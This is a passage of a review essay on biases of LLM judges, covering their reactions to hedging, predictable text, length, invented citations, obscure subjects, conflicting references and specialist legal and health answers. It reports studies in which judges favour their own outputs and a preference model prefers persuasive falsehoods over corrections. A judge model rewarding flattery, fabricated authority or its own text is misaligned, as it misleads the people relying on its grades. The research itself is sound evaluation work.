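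Human reviewers had scored the original papers but never saw the rewrites. They might well have marked down a paper with nine times the usual number of hedges too, so this experiment shows that LLM judges react to stated confidence but doesn't show whether they react more than people do.

Penalizing a hedged answer can be reasonable if models hedge when they are likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. A judge with no other evidence would therefore do better by trusting hedged answers less. The improvement would be slight, because three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance. A judge with a reference answer has no such reason to penalize hedging, and EMBER's judges all had reference answers.

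### Fluency

Researchers measure the predictability of a text by its perplexity. A language model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on what came before. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the model gave each token in a text a probability of one in six, the text's perplexity would be 6, the same as if each token were picked at random from six equally likely options. Low perplexity means the model gave the text's tokens high probabilities.

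*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compares GPT-4's ratings of 1,600 summaries of news articles with human experts' ratings of the same summaries. The table shows the average perplexity, calculated with a GPT-3 model, of summaries that received a 2 and of those that received a 5.

| Criterion | GPT-4: rated 2 | GPT-4: rated 5 | Experts: rated 2 | Experts: rated 5 |
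|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| Consistency with the article | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |

The experts also rated more predictable summaries higher, which may be reasonable, since a garbled summary is both worse and harder to predict. The bias is how much more GPT-4 favors predictable summaries than the experts do. It is large for coherence and almost absent for fluency, where predictability is arguably part of what the rating should measure. Consistency is the rating closest to truth, because it measures whether the facts match the article. For consistency, the difference in predictability between low-rated and high-rated summaries was about one and a half times as large for GPT-4 as for the experts.

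Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured whether LLM judges favor probable text more than people do. They put the judge's and the humans' scores on a common scale, subtracted the human score from the judge's, and correlated the difference with the log-probability of the text. Subtracting the human score removes whatever credit people also give to predictable text. A correlation of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the more probable a text is, the more the judge overrates it.

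When judging sentences that describe database entries, GPT-3.5 had a bias score of 0.38 and Llama 2 13B had one of 0.17. When judging corrected grammar, they had scores of 0.43 and 0.21. Bias was greater for relevance and coverage of the data, which a judge can assess only by comparing the sentence with its input, than for fluency. The result is less clear because the study used Llama 2's probabilities in place of GPT-3.5's, which weren't available, and because log-probability adds up over a whole text, which makes short texts look more probable than long ones.

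Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found a similar pattern in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 33,000 conversations in which a person had chosen between two models' responses. As the difference in perplexity between the responses grew, most of the judges shifted towards the more predictable one further than people did. For most models, it made little difference whether the judge had written that response itself. They proposed that some models prefer their own output because they find it more predictable.

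Later work gives reasons to doubt that familiarity affects judges so strongly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own responses, 9 marked them down and 3 did neither, which is hard to explain if judges mainly reward text they find predictable. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing only the name of the supposed author changed the scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs of similar perplexity and found that judges still favoured their own code, though the preference nearly disappeared on health questions.

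None of these fluency studies made a text more predictable while holding its content fixed, so something else about predictable texts could explain the higher marks. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also rewrote the papers with the wider or narrower vocabulary typical of native and non-native academic English, and this made little difference to the scores. Vocabulary is related to predictability but not the same, and a wider vocabulary may even make a text harder to predict.

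Wataoka and colleagues suggest that high-perplexity text may come from fields the judge doesn't fully understand. If so, a judge that gives predictable text higher scores would underrate a true but unusual statement about a little-known botanist and overrate the kind of guess any model would make. This is plausible, but the judges in these studies rated summaries, short descriptions and chat, and none of the studies separated the results by how well known the subject was.

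### Length, formatting and citations

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), GPT-4, crowdworkers and experts graded the same items, and all favoured longer answers, GPT-4 the most and the experts the least. This is one of the clearer cases of a judge showing a human bias more strongly than people do, although GPT-4 is now an old model. In Yin and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b rejected longer wrong answers to school mathematics problems at least 94% of the time, while Gemma did so 76% of the time. Formatting rarely misled any of the three, which chose the right solution 91–98% of the time even when it was in plain text and the wrong one had neat equations and step headings.

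Invented citations misled the judges far more than confident wording did. Yin and colleagues added fabricated studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to wrong answers but not to right ones. Claude's accuracy was 78.8%, gpt-oss-120b's was 71.2%, and Gemma's was 51.0%, no better than chance. Claude had scored 99.0% in the test of confident wording, which drew on the same benchmark, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain its errors here. When the prompt warned Claude about appeals to authority, its accuracy rose to 90.6%.

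Citing a source amounts to claiming that support exists, so this result is more worrying for obscure subjects than the results on tone. A judge that has never seen the supposed source can't rule it out without searching, and Smith and colleagues found that models' references are less likely to be real on topics with few publications. However, Yin and colleagues didn't give these items to people, and a reader who can't look up the study may be just as impressed.

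The design also added jargon along with the citations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses a cleaner edit that inserts citation markers without changing the answer's wording. Applying that edit to claims about well-known and little-known subjects would separate the effect of citations from that of scholarly-sounding prose.

### People are not immune either

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked models for how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors in the results. The researchers then checked a subset of 300 carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error:

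| Instructed style | Researchers | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

The assertive outputs contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught roughly one in eleven. The exact rates are uncertain, because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style and knew what they were looking for. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, chance or length alone can't easily explain why the crowdworkers found fewer errors in the styles where the researchers found more.

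The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for examining two outputs for every type of error, and evidently many didn't check very hard. Letting people search therefore doesn't guarantee that they will, which matters for any study that uses "humans with internet access" as its standard.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested people who could not look anything up. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. For each misconception, a model wrote one response that corrected it with an explanation and another that agreed with it persuasively. The persuasive response was the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers compared each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the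 misconceptions got harder.

The researchers gave the same choice to the preference model used to train Claude 2. A preference model predicts which response people would prefer, so it does much the same job as a judge. It too usually chose the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the falsehood 45% of the time. When the correction was brief and unexplained, it chose the falsehood in 95% of all cases. The comparison between people and the model isn't fair, because the difficulty levels were based on Claude 2's own beliefs, which made the hardest items the ones most likely to mislead a closely related model.

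People are a good standard when they have the answer or have looked it up properly. EMBER's graders had a reference, and hedges hardly affected their grades. People who have done neither judge a persuasive claim partly by its wording. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers validate judges by their correlation with human ratings without establishing that the ratings measure what they should. For example, a judge that agreed closely with Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers would miss the same assertively worded errors.

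### Does confident wording help more when the subject is obscure?

No study found so far varies the wording of a claim and the rarity of its subject separately and tests the results on both LLM judges and people. Sharma and colleagues come closest by comparing persuasive falsehoods with corrections at different levels of difficulty. But their falsehoods are popular misconceptions, which the judge has probably read many times, so they are nearly the opposite of obscure facts. Every falsehood was also persuasive, so there is no plain version to compare it with.

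Researchers could reasonably start with EMBER, whose answers already come in plain, confident and hedged versions. They could sort the questions by the page views of their subjects and run the judges without the reference answers. They would also need many more wrong answers. EMBER has 309 in total, so the least-viewed third of its questions might contain about a hundred, enough to measure a false-accept rate only to within about nine percentage points.

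## Do judges make more mistakes when the subject is obscure?

Judges seem to make more mistakes about obscure subjects when they grade from memory, but most studies that compare obscure subjects with familiar ones don't report which kind of mistake. In *CoLoTa*, for example, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) replaced the famous people and places in true-or-false claims with little-known ones, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. It may have accepted more false claims, rejected more true ones, or both. When judges have a reference answer, they can make fewer mistakes about obscure subjects than about familiar ones, because a judge that knows little about a subject has less reason to overrule the reference.

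### Grading claims from memory

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from PopQA, turned the answers into single claims, and sorted them into five groups by how popular their subjects were on Wikipedia. Small models then scored each claim without looking anything up.

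The study compared 18 scoring methods. In one, which works much like an LLM judge, the model is given ten worked examples, reasons about the claim and writes a score. Others use the probability the model assigns to the claim's text, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations.

Text probability was a fairly useful clue to whether claims about famous subjects were true, but it became less useful as subjects became less popular, and it failed on the rarest ones. If judges favor predictable text, as the studies of fluency suggest, they are relying on a clue that is nearly worthless for obscure subjects.

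The method that resembles a judge did comparatively well on the rarest subjects and lost its advantage as popularity rose. This result compares methods, so it doesn't mean the model graded obscure claims more accurately than familiar ones. But it is evidence against the idea that asking a model for a verdict is an especially bad way to check obscure claims. The best method in all five groups was a classifier trained on the model's activations, which suggests that activations contain some information about rare facts that models' stated verdicts don't reflect.

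These results can't show whether the models accepted or rejected too many claims, because the measure is ROC-AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. If a judge trusted every obscure claim a little more than it should, it would accept more false claims but still rank the obscure claims in the same order, so the ROC-AUC for that group wouldn't change.

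Toroghi and colleagues' test is less controlled but easier to interpret. They took claims and questions from two existing datasets and rewrote them around obscure entities from Wikidata, choosing replacements that appear in far fewer of its facts. Half of the 3,300 items are claims that a model has to call true or false, which is what a judge without a reference does. These are the results on the claims when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no examples:

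| Model | Accuracy: original claims | Accuracy: obscure claims | Obscure claims answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 97% | 74% |
| OpenAI o1 | 93% | 71% | 99% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92% | 66% | 100% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 58% | 86% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 42% | 71% | 59% |

The last column is accuracy divided by the share of claims answered. Llama's accuracy halved, but much of that drop came from declining to answer, which is reasonable when you don't know. GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini almost always gave a verdict. GPT-4o's share of wrong verdicts rose from 8% to 25%, but the results don't separate false claims it accepted from true claims it rejected.

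Toroghi and colleagues also checked the facts o1 stated while answering the dataset's questions. Wikidata supported 95% of them for the original questions and 69% for the obscure ones. So o1 often filled gaps in its knowledge with invented facts, and a judge that does this can give a detailed, convincing reason for a wrong grade. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the gap is probably smaller for current ones, at least for entities that have a Wikipedia page.

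### Biographies and the people in them

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) compared judges with people on longer texts. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, split the biographies into short statements of one fact each, and paid freelancers to check the statements against Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the average share of a biography's statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, the older InstructGPT 42.5%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

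The researchers then had language models check the biographies. Judging from memory, ChatGPT gave its own biographies 90.1%. It gave InstructGPT's biographies 82.1%, nearly double the human score. A smaller judge based on Llama 7B scored InstructGPT's biographies too high, at 49.6%, and Perplexity AI's too low, at 36.8%.

People using Wikipedia credited 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies, so the other 41.7% should have failed. ChatGPT, an early judge working without sources, credited 90.1%. It must therefore have accepted at least 31.8 of those 41.7 percentage points, an FAR of at least 76% if every biography counts equally.

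The study doesn't show that rarity made the judge more lenient, because it groups results by rarity only for the models that wrote the biographies. The share of ChatGPT's facts that people found to be supported fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least. If the judge accepted 76% of unsupported facts about everybody and never rejected a supported one, it would score the biographies of the best-known people at 95% instead of 80%, and those of the rarest at 80% instead of 16%. Its scores would hide most of the drop in accuracy, and the overstatement would grow from 15 points to 64, even though the judge was equally lenient with everybody.

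Giving the ChatGPT judge passages from Wikipedia lowered its score for ChatGPT's biographies to 65.1%, much closer to the human score of 58.3%. Most of its remaining errors were in accepting unsupported facts. Search also works less well for obscure subjects. Perplexity AI's accuracy fell by half from the most common people to the rarest, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes how the neural search tools that supply models with documents work mainly for common entities.

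A judge that checks facts one at a time can wrongly accept a text even when its search is perfect. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley that combines facts about an American football figure and a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact for one man or the other, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%. More knowledge wouldn't prevent this false acceptance either, because the judge doesn't check whether the facts are about the same person. The risk is probably bigger with obscure people, because their names are less likely to bring one particular person to mind.

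### What changes when the judge has a reference answer?

A judge without a reference answer can rely only on its own knowledge. When a judge does have a reference, that knowledge can keep it from following the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tests this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and checking whether judges follow them.

The researchers used four question sets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA, SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). Each question had a real answer, a substitute answer and a sentence stating each. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the sentence that matches the reference it sees and reject the other, even if the reference is false. Some substitutes were random answers of the same type. For example, the reference answer to a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle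 Book* became the actor Bing Russell. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5, such as replacing Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann in a question about the best goalkeeper.

Thirteen judges graded the sentences. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points under random swaps, depending on the question set, and by 8 to 22 points under plausible ones. GPT-5's fell by less than 3 points in every case. Larger models weren't reliably better, but models trained to reason at length were. The ordinary version of Qwen3 30B lost 13 to 49 points under random swaps, while the reasoning version lost 2 to 14.

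The type of error depended on the judge. This table shows the error rates on SciQ after a random swap:

| Judge | Rejected the answer that matched the swapped reference | Accepted the original answer, which contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 7.3% | 76.0% |
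| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o mostly rejected answers that it should have accepted under its instructions. The small reasoning model instead accepted three quarters of the answers that contradicted the reference. These verdicts count as errors here, even though the rejected answers were in fact false and the accepted ones correct. The experiment therefore measures whether judges follow the reference, not whether they can recognise the truth.

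Several results suggest that the judges' own beliefs cause the drop in accuracy. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the substitute reference, its accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could follow an incorrect reference when it matched their own answer. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, where a model is less likely to have a firm belief. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the drop on SciQ under random swaps from 49 points to 66. The researchers inspected 50 cases by hand in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in each the judge had used its own knowledge instead of the reference. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference helped, but its accuracy still fell by 34 points.

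The researchers then varied how famous the substitute was. When the answer to a question was a person, they replaced it with one of the 50 most-viewed or 50 least-viewed people in PopQA. Every judge's accuracy fell more when the substitute was famous. A judge has a lot of information about Dwayne Johnson that conflicts with a reference saying he played the Elephant Man. It has less information that conflicts with a reference naming an obscure person, so it accepts the reference.

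**This is the opposite of what you would expect from a judge without a reference.** Familiarity helps a judge that has to decide what is true, but it gives a judge with a reference more chances to overrule that reference. If the same holds for the subjects of questions, judges with references should reject fewer answers that match the reference on obscure subjects than on familiar ones. That is an improvement only if the reference is right. If the reference is wrong, a judge that knows nothing about the subject will accept the false answer and reject the true one.

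However, the study varied the fame of the inserted answer, not the fame of the question's subject. A famous name may also seem more absurd to the judge, which can tell that it doesn't fit, and absurdity alone might explain the result. Comparing the question sets gives weak evidence about subjects. GPT-4o's smallest drop under random swaps was on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and its largest was on SciQ, which covers standard science. The researchers attribute PopQA's small drop partly to its many "who" questions, which still make sense after a swap. Sorting the PopQA questions by page views could separate the two explanations.

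### A misleading result about biomedical names

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) seems at first to offer evidence that judges overrate claims about unfamiliar subjects. Entity alignment means deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 rated such decisions from 0 to 10 for general databases such as Wikidata and for two medical vocabularies, MeSH and SNOMED CT. The paper describes a ratio as "inflated" for the biomedical records and "compressed" for the general ones.

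But the ratio is the variance of a judge's scores under a short prompt divided by the variance under a detailed one, so it measures how spread out the scores are, not how high. The short prompt made scores more varied on biomedical records (ratios of 1.17 to 1.35) and more uniform on general ones (0.21 to 0.81). The pairs in this experiment were also all true matches, for which a high score is correct. We therefore can't tell from the ratios whether judges accept false claims about biomedical entities.

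In a more relevant part of the experiment, the researchers hid the entities' names. More than 60% of the biomedical scores then fell by over two points in six of the nine combinations of judge and prompt, while on the general databases no more than 16% ever fell that far. Since the pairs did match, the judges were moving towards rejecting right answers. They evidently depended more on names when the concepts were specialised, but the biomedical records also share few other details, so a person might have had just as little evidence to use.

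When Ravideshik and Kejriwal asked the models to decide for themselves whether two records matched, ROC-AUC was 0.93–0.95 on the biomedical pairs. On the general pairs it ranged from about 0.47 to 1.00, depending on the databases and on the system that had proposed the matches. Scores varied far more within the general pairs than between the two domains, so it is hard to attribute much to unfamiliarity.

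### Harder questions, worse answer keys and conflicting sources

Apart from not knowing an obscure subject, a judge may make more mistakes because the questions are harder. In *CoLoTa*, the vague claim "All nuns act in holy ways" became a claim that Léocadie Gascoin considered her job to be holy. To judge the second claim, a model has to know that she was a nun and reason from that. The researchers also deliberately added steps to some items. In one, they replaced Tokyo with a little-known person born in a little-known city, rather than with the city itself. So part of GPT-4o's 20-point drop may come from longer chains of reasoning. On the dataset's questions, the share of o1's answers with entirely valid reasoning also fell from 100% to 83%, though missing facts might have contributed.

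Answer keys for obscure subjects are another problem, because the people who write them have less information to work with. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by Perplexity AI that their annotators had marked as unsupported. Three were annotation errors. One of these said that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia confirms on the newspaper's page but not on his. Another seven contradicted nothing specific, but the annotators had read the whole page and concluded that it would have mentioned the fact if it were true. That inference is sensible for a film star with a long article, but poor when the article is only three paragraphs long.

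Such errors in the answer key can make a judge seem to accept more false claims than it does. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of false claims and 95% of true ones, and one in ten claims marked false in the key is true. The measured FAR would be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 95% = 18.5%, nearly twice the real rate. If the key is accurate for famous subjects but has this many errors for obscure ones, the judge will seem to get worse with obscurity even though its behaviour is the same. Using a model to write the key doesn't avoid the problem. Vazhentsev and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label the claims in another of their long-tail datasets, so the key there depends on that model's ability to check obscure facts.

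Sources may also disagree about the answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions about facts on which two web pages give incompatible accounts, both with independent support. The pages are ones that standard quality filters would remove from training data. The best of the 32 models tested gave both accounts 52.4% of the time and only one account on nearly all the other questions.

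Most question sets list a single answer, so when sources support two accounts, a judge that follows the answer key will reject a supported answer if it gives the other account. A judge without a key may do the same, since it will probably know only the more common account. Pan and colleagues found that models were more likely to give both accounts when more documents in their web collection supported the less common one. They avoided the problem in their own grading by showing the judge both accounts and having it mark an answer that gave only one as incomplete rather than wrong.

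Support for an account doesn't make it true, though. One of the sample questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, is about Barack Obama's birthplace, and its answer key lists both Honolulu and Mombasa as accepted answers. A judge that correctly rejected Mombasa would be marked wrong.

The same sample has questions about Mother Teresa, Shakespeare and the 1918 influenza pandemic, so sources disagree about famous subjects too. ElephantBench can't show whether sources disagree more often about obscure subjects, because it contains only disputed facts. To test that, researchers would have to draw facts at random from subjects with many page views and subjects with few, and count how many in each group have conflicting accounts.

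## Do judges overrate answers in specialist fields?

Judges overrate specialist answers in some tests and underrate them in others, even when the judge is the same model. GPT-4o gave three failed legal exam scripts between 85 and 90 points out of 100, while the official committee gave them between 8 and 37. In a test on fire-safety law, GPT-4o graded more strictly than the people who checked its grading.

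A subject can be specialist without being obscure. Many web pages discuss diabetes and anxiety, so a judge may have been trained on a lot of text about a field and still lack an expert's ability to tell which mistakes matter.

### Health: judges agree more with lay people than with experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 prompts for each field on common concerns, such as food allergies or depression, and collected an answer to each prompt from both GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4, the experts and ten lay people per field, hired online, picked the better answer in each pair without a reference answer. The researchers also tried telling GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist.

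| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with expert persona, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge with expert persona, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

A coin toss would match the experts half the time, so 60–64% is a poor result. (The paper's abstract gives only the higher figures, from the judge with the persona.)

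The differences rest on very few prompts, though. Every figure for the judge is a multiple of 4%, as you would get by comparing one verdict per prompt over 25 prompts. If the researchers counted that way, the persona made the judge agree with the experts on one more prompt in each field and with the lay people on one fewer, which could easily be chance. The gap between lay people and experts would be four prompts in dietetics and five in mental health. The paper reports this gap as highly significant (p < 0.0001), but 25 prompts can't produce a p-value that small. Counting all ten people's votes separately could, but votes on the same prompts aren't independent.

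The experts looked for outdated, misleading or harmful advice. One dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes should have stressed the dangers of the ketogenic diet. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 did not flag problems like these. Its explanations mostly repeated details from the answers and praised the more thorough one, while the experts often preferred a shorter answer that wouldn't overwhelm a client. GPT-4 and the experts did agree that a good answer refers people to a professional.

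GPT-4 explained its choices only after making them, so the explanations may not give its real reasons. A judge that overlooks harmful advice will presumably score that advice too high, but GPT-4 gave no scores in this study and is now an old model. The study therefore doesn't show whether a current judge would score a clinical answer higher than a physician would.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 resembles lay people because developers train models mainly on lay people's preferences. A simpler explanation is that neither GPT-4 nor the lay people had a clinician's knowledge, so both relied on what they could see in the text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

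The results for the single-quality questions suggest that a judge may grade poorly even when a lot has been written about a subject. When asked which answer was more accurate, the judge and the experts agreed 80% of the time in mental health but only 56% in dietetics. The researchers attribute the lower agreement in dietetics to fads and conflicting advice, which would make the problem unreliable text rather than scarce text. But each percentage is based on only about ten questions.

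Some developers of clinical tools choose a judge before any expert has checked it. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score feedback for dental hygiene students on 200 invented scenarios, and favoured local judges whose scores resembled those of two commercial ones. They acknowledge that judges can agree because they share a bias. One commercial judge flagged some facts as invented that none of the other four flagged. Without a dental hygienist's verdict, nobody can tell whether that judge was wrong or the other four missed the problem.

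### High marks for failed legal judgments

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) compared an LLM judge's marks with official marks on a Polish legal exam. Three models sat the exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote one judgment on the same case, and the official committee marked it out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments using criteria from the committee's documents, with the official answers in its prompt.

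| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: judge | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee | Claude 4 Sonnet: judge | Bielik 11B: committee | Bielik 11B: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Reasoning and wording of the ruling (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
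| Language and style (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

The judge was most generous on criteria that take legal knowledge to mark. It overrated GPT-4.1 by 51 points, 50 of them on the criteria for legal provisions and facts. It overrated Claude by 60 points, 47 of them on the same criteria. Its language scores for both were within a point of the committee's. For use of the law, GPT-4o gave each of the three scripts 28 out of 30, while the committee gave each zero. The committee found provisions that were irrelevant, misapplied or, in Claude's script, nonexistent.

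Fluent writing may have helped GPT-4.1, since even the committee thought the scripts looked sound at first and found the errors only on closer reading. But fluency can't explain why GPT-4o gave 85 to Bielik, a small Polish model whose script the committee found too terse to understand.

The official answers evidently didn't prevent any of this. They list the correct findings, for example that the appeal arrived in time and that the appellant had overpaid the fee. According to the researchers, all three scripts named a panel of three adjudicators when a single adjudicator should have heard the case, a point the official answers covered. Checking a long legal document against a list of findings is much harder than checking a name or a number against a reference, and most of the marks were for how well the script applied the law.

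The test was very small, with three scripts and one judge. The scripts were in Polish, which may have made marking harder for GPT-4o. The committee also knew that models had written them, because the law ruled out blind marking. Its members said the scripts were so unlike human ones that knowing this made no difference. Even if it did, prejudice is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points. Because every script failed, the exam also can't show whether GPT-4o would mark a good judgment too low.

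### The Thai bar exam: are the judges generous or just cautious?

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 LLM judges mark the same 15 essay answers out of 10. All of them had the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation. Few of the studies so far have given people and LLM judges the same evidence.

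The examiners gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The candidate reached the right conclusions but never cited Section 1023/1 of the civil code, an exception for people acting in good faith, which is decisive in the official answer. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0–1 points with unusable reasoning, 5–6 with acceptable reasoning and 7–8 with good reasoning. The regulation has no rule for a missing citation. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave the answer 5.5 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6.

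The other answers suggest that judges do commit themselves, although scores like these could mean that they avoid it. Three of the 15 answers were missing the same citation, and the table shows them separately.

| Marker | Average on the 3 disputed answers | Average on the other 12 | Lowest and highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1.33 | 5.50 | 0 and 9 |
| Examiner B | 6.67 | 6.25 | 4 and 9 |
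| Examiner C | 7.17 | 6.08 | 3 and 9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6.00 | 5.92 | 4 and 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.83 | 6.21 | 4 and 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.00 | 6.25 | 4.5 and 9 |

The three judges used about as much of the scale as examiners B and C, and Gemini gave the only 10. On the 12 undisputed answers, the judges averaged 6.1 and the examiners 5.9, so there is little sign that the judges were generous overall either. The judges seem to have put the disputed answers in the regulation's middle category on purpose. In all nine cases, the judge's explanation named the missing section and the answer got partial credit, whereas GPT-4o's comments on the Polish scripts largely overlooked the weaknesses that the committee found. But neither B nor C gave any answer less than 3, so we can't tell how these judges would score a really bad one.

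On the disputed answers, all 26 judges averaged higher than examiner A and 21 averaged lower than examiner C, so whether they were generous depends on which examiner is the standard. GPT-5.4 Nano came nearest to A, at 2.33, but no judge consistently marked as A did. Some lenient judges clearly marked the conclusion alone. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete but still gave these answers 7.5 to 8 because the result was right.

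A's reading is legitimate, since the regulation supports either view. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that researchers who pick whichever judge agrees best with a panel of examiners will end up with the majority's reading and never see the stricter one. High agreement between judges doesn't solve this problem. The three main judges agreed with each other far more than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 against 0.36. (Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it also works for scores.) Almost all of that gap came from the three disputed answers, on which the examiners split and none of the three judges took the stricter view. Without those answers, the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.73.

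The grading rules probably kept some of the marks down. When the researchers removed the regulation from the prompt but kept the official answer, GPT-5.4 Pro's average rose by 0.87 points. Removing the official answer instead reduced consistency among the three judges more, lowering alpha to 0.47, compared with 0.57 without the regulation.

A judge's own ability in law mattered less. Eight of the judges had taken the exam themselves, graded by examiners who didn't know that any candidates were models. Grok 4.1 Fast came last of the eight with 8 points out of 30, below the student average of 12, while Claude 4.6 Opus tied for first with 20. When these two judged with the official answer, their marks followed examiner C's about equally closely, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.72. This fits what Krumdick and colleagues found with finance questions, where a correct reference made up for most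 of what a judge didn't know.

### A judge that was stricter than people

GPT-4o was too strict in *Beyond Case Law*, although it had official answers there too. The questions came from members of the public who had asked South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules, and the agency's published replies served as the references. The judge had to pass an answer only if it was factually correct and comprehensive enough relative to the reply. This is how its verdicts on GPT-4o's own answers compared with those of human raters:

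| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The raters passed 72.0% of all the answers and the judge passed 62.1%, so the judge understated accuracy by almost ten points. It was grading its own model's answers, so any favouritism was too weak to offset its strictness.

The researchers looked at individual cases to find out why, and found that the judge treated the agency's reply as if it were complete. It failed true but underspecified answers, and it also tended to penalise answers for adding details when the reply was brief. The few answers it wrongly accepted were typically generic and left out a necessary detail, such as the ministry concerned.

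The human raters were two of the paper's authors, not lawyers or fire-safety officers. They had the official reply and the relevant legal text, and they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88). But that doesn't establish that an expert would agree with them. An officer at the agency might well have failed some of the underspecified answers they accepted. If so, the judge made fewer wrong rejections than the 10.8% figure suggests.

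### A policy no model could know from training

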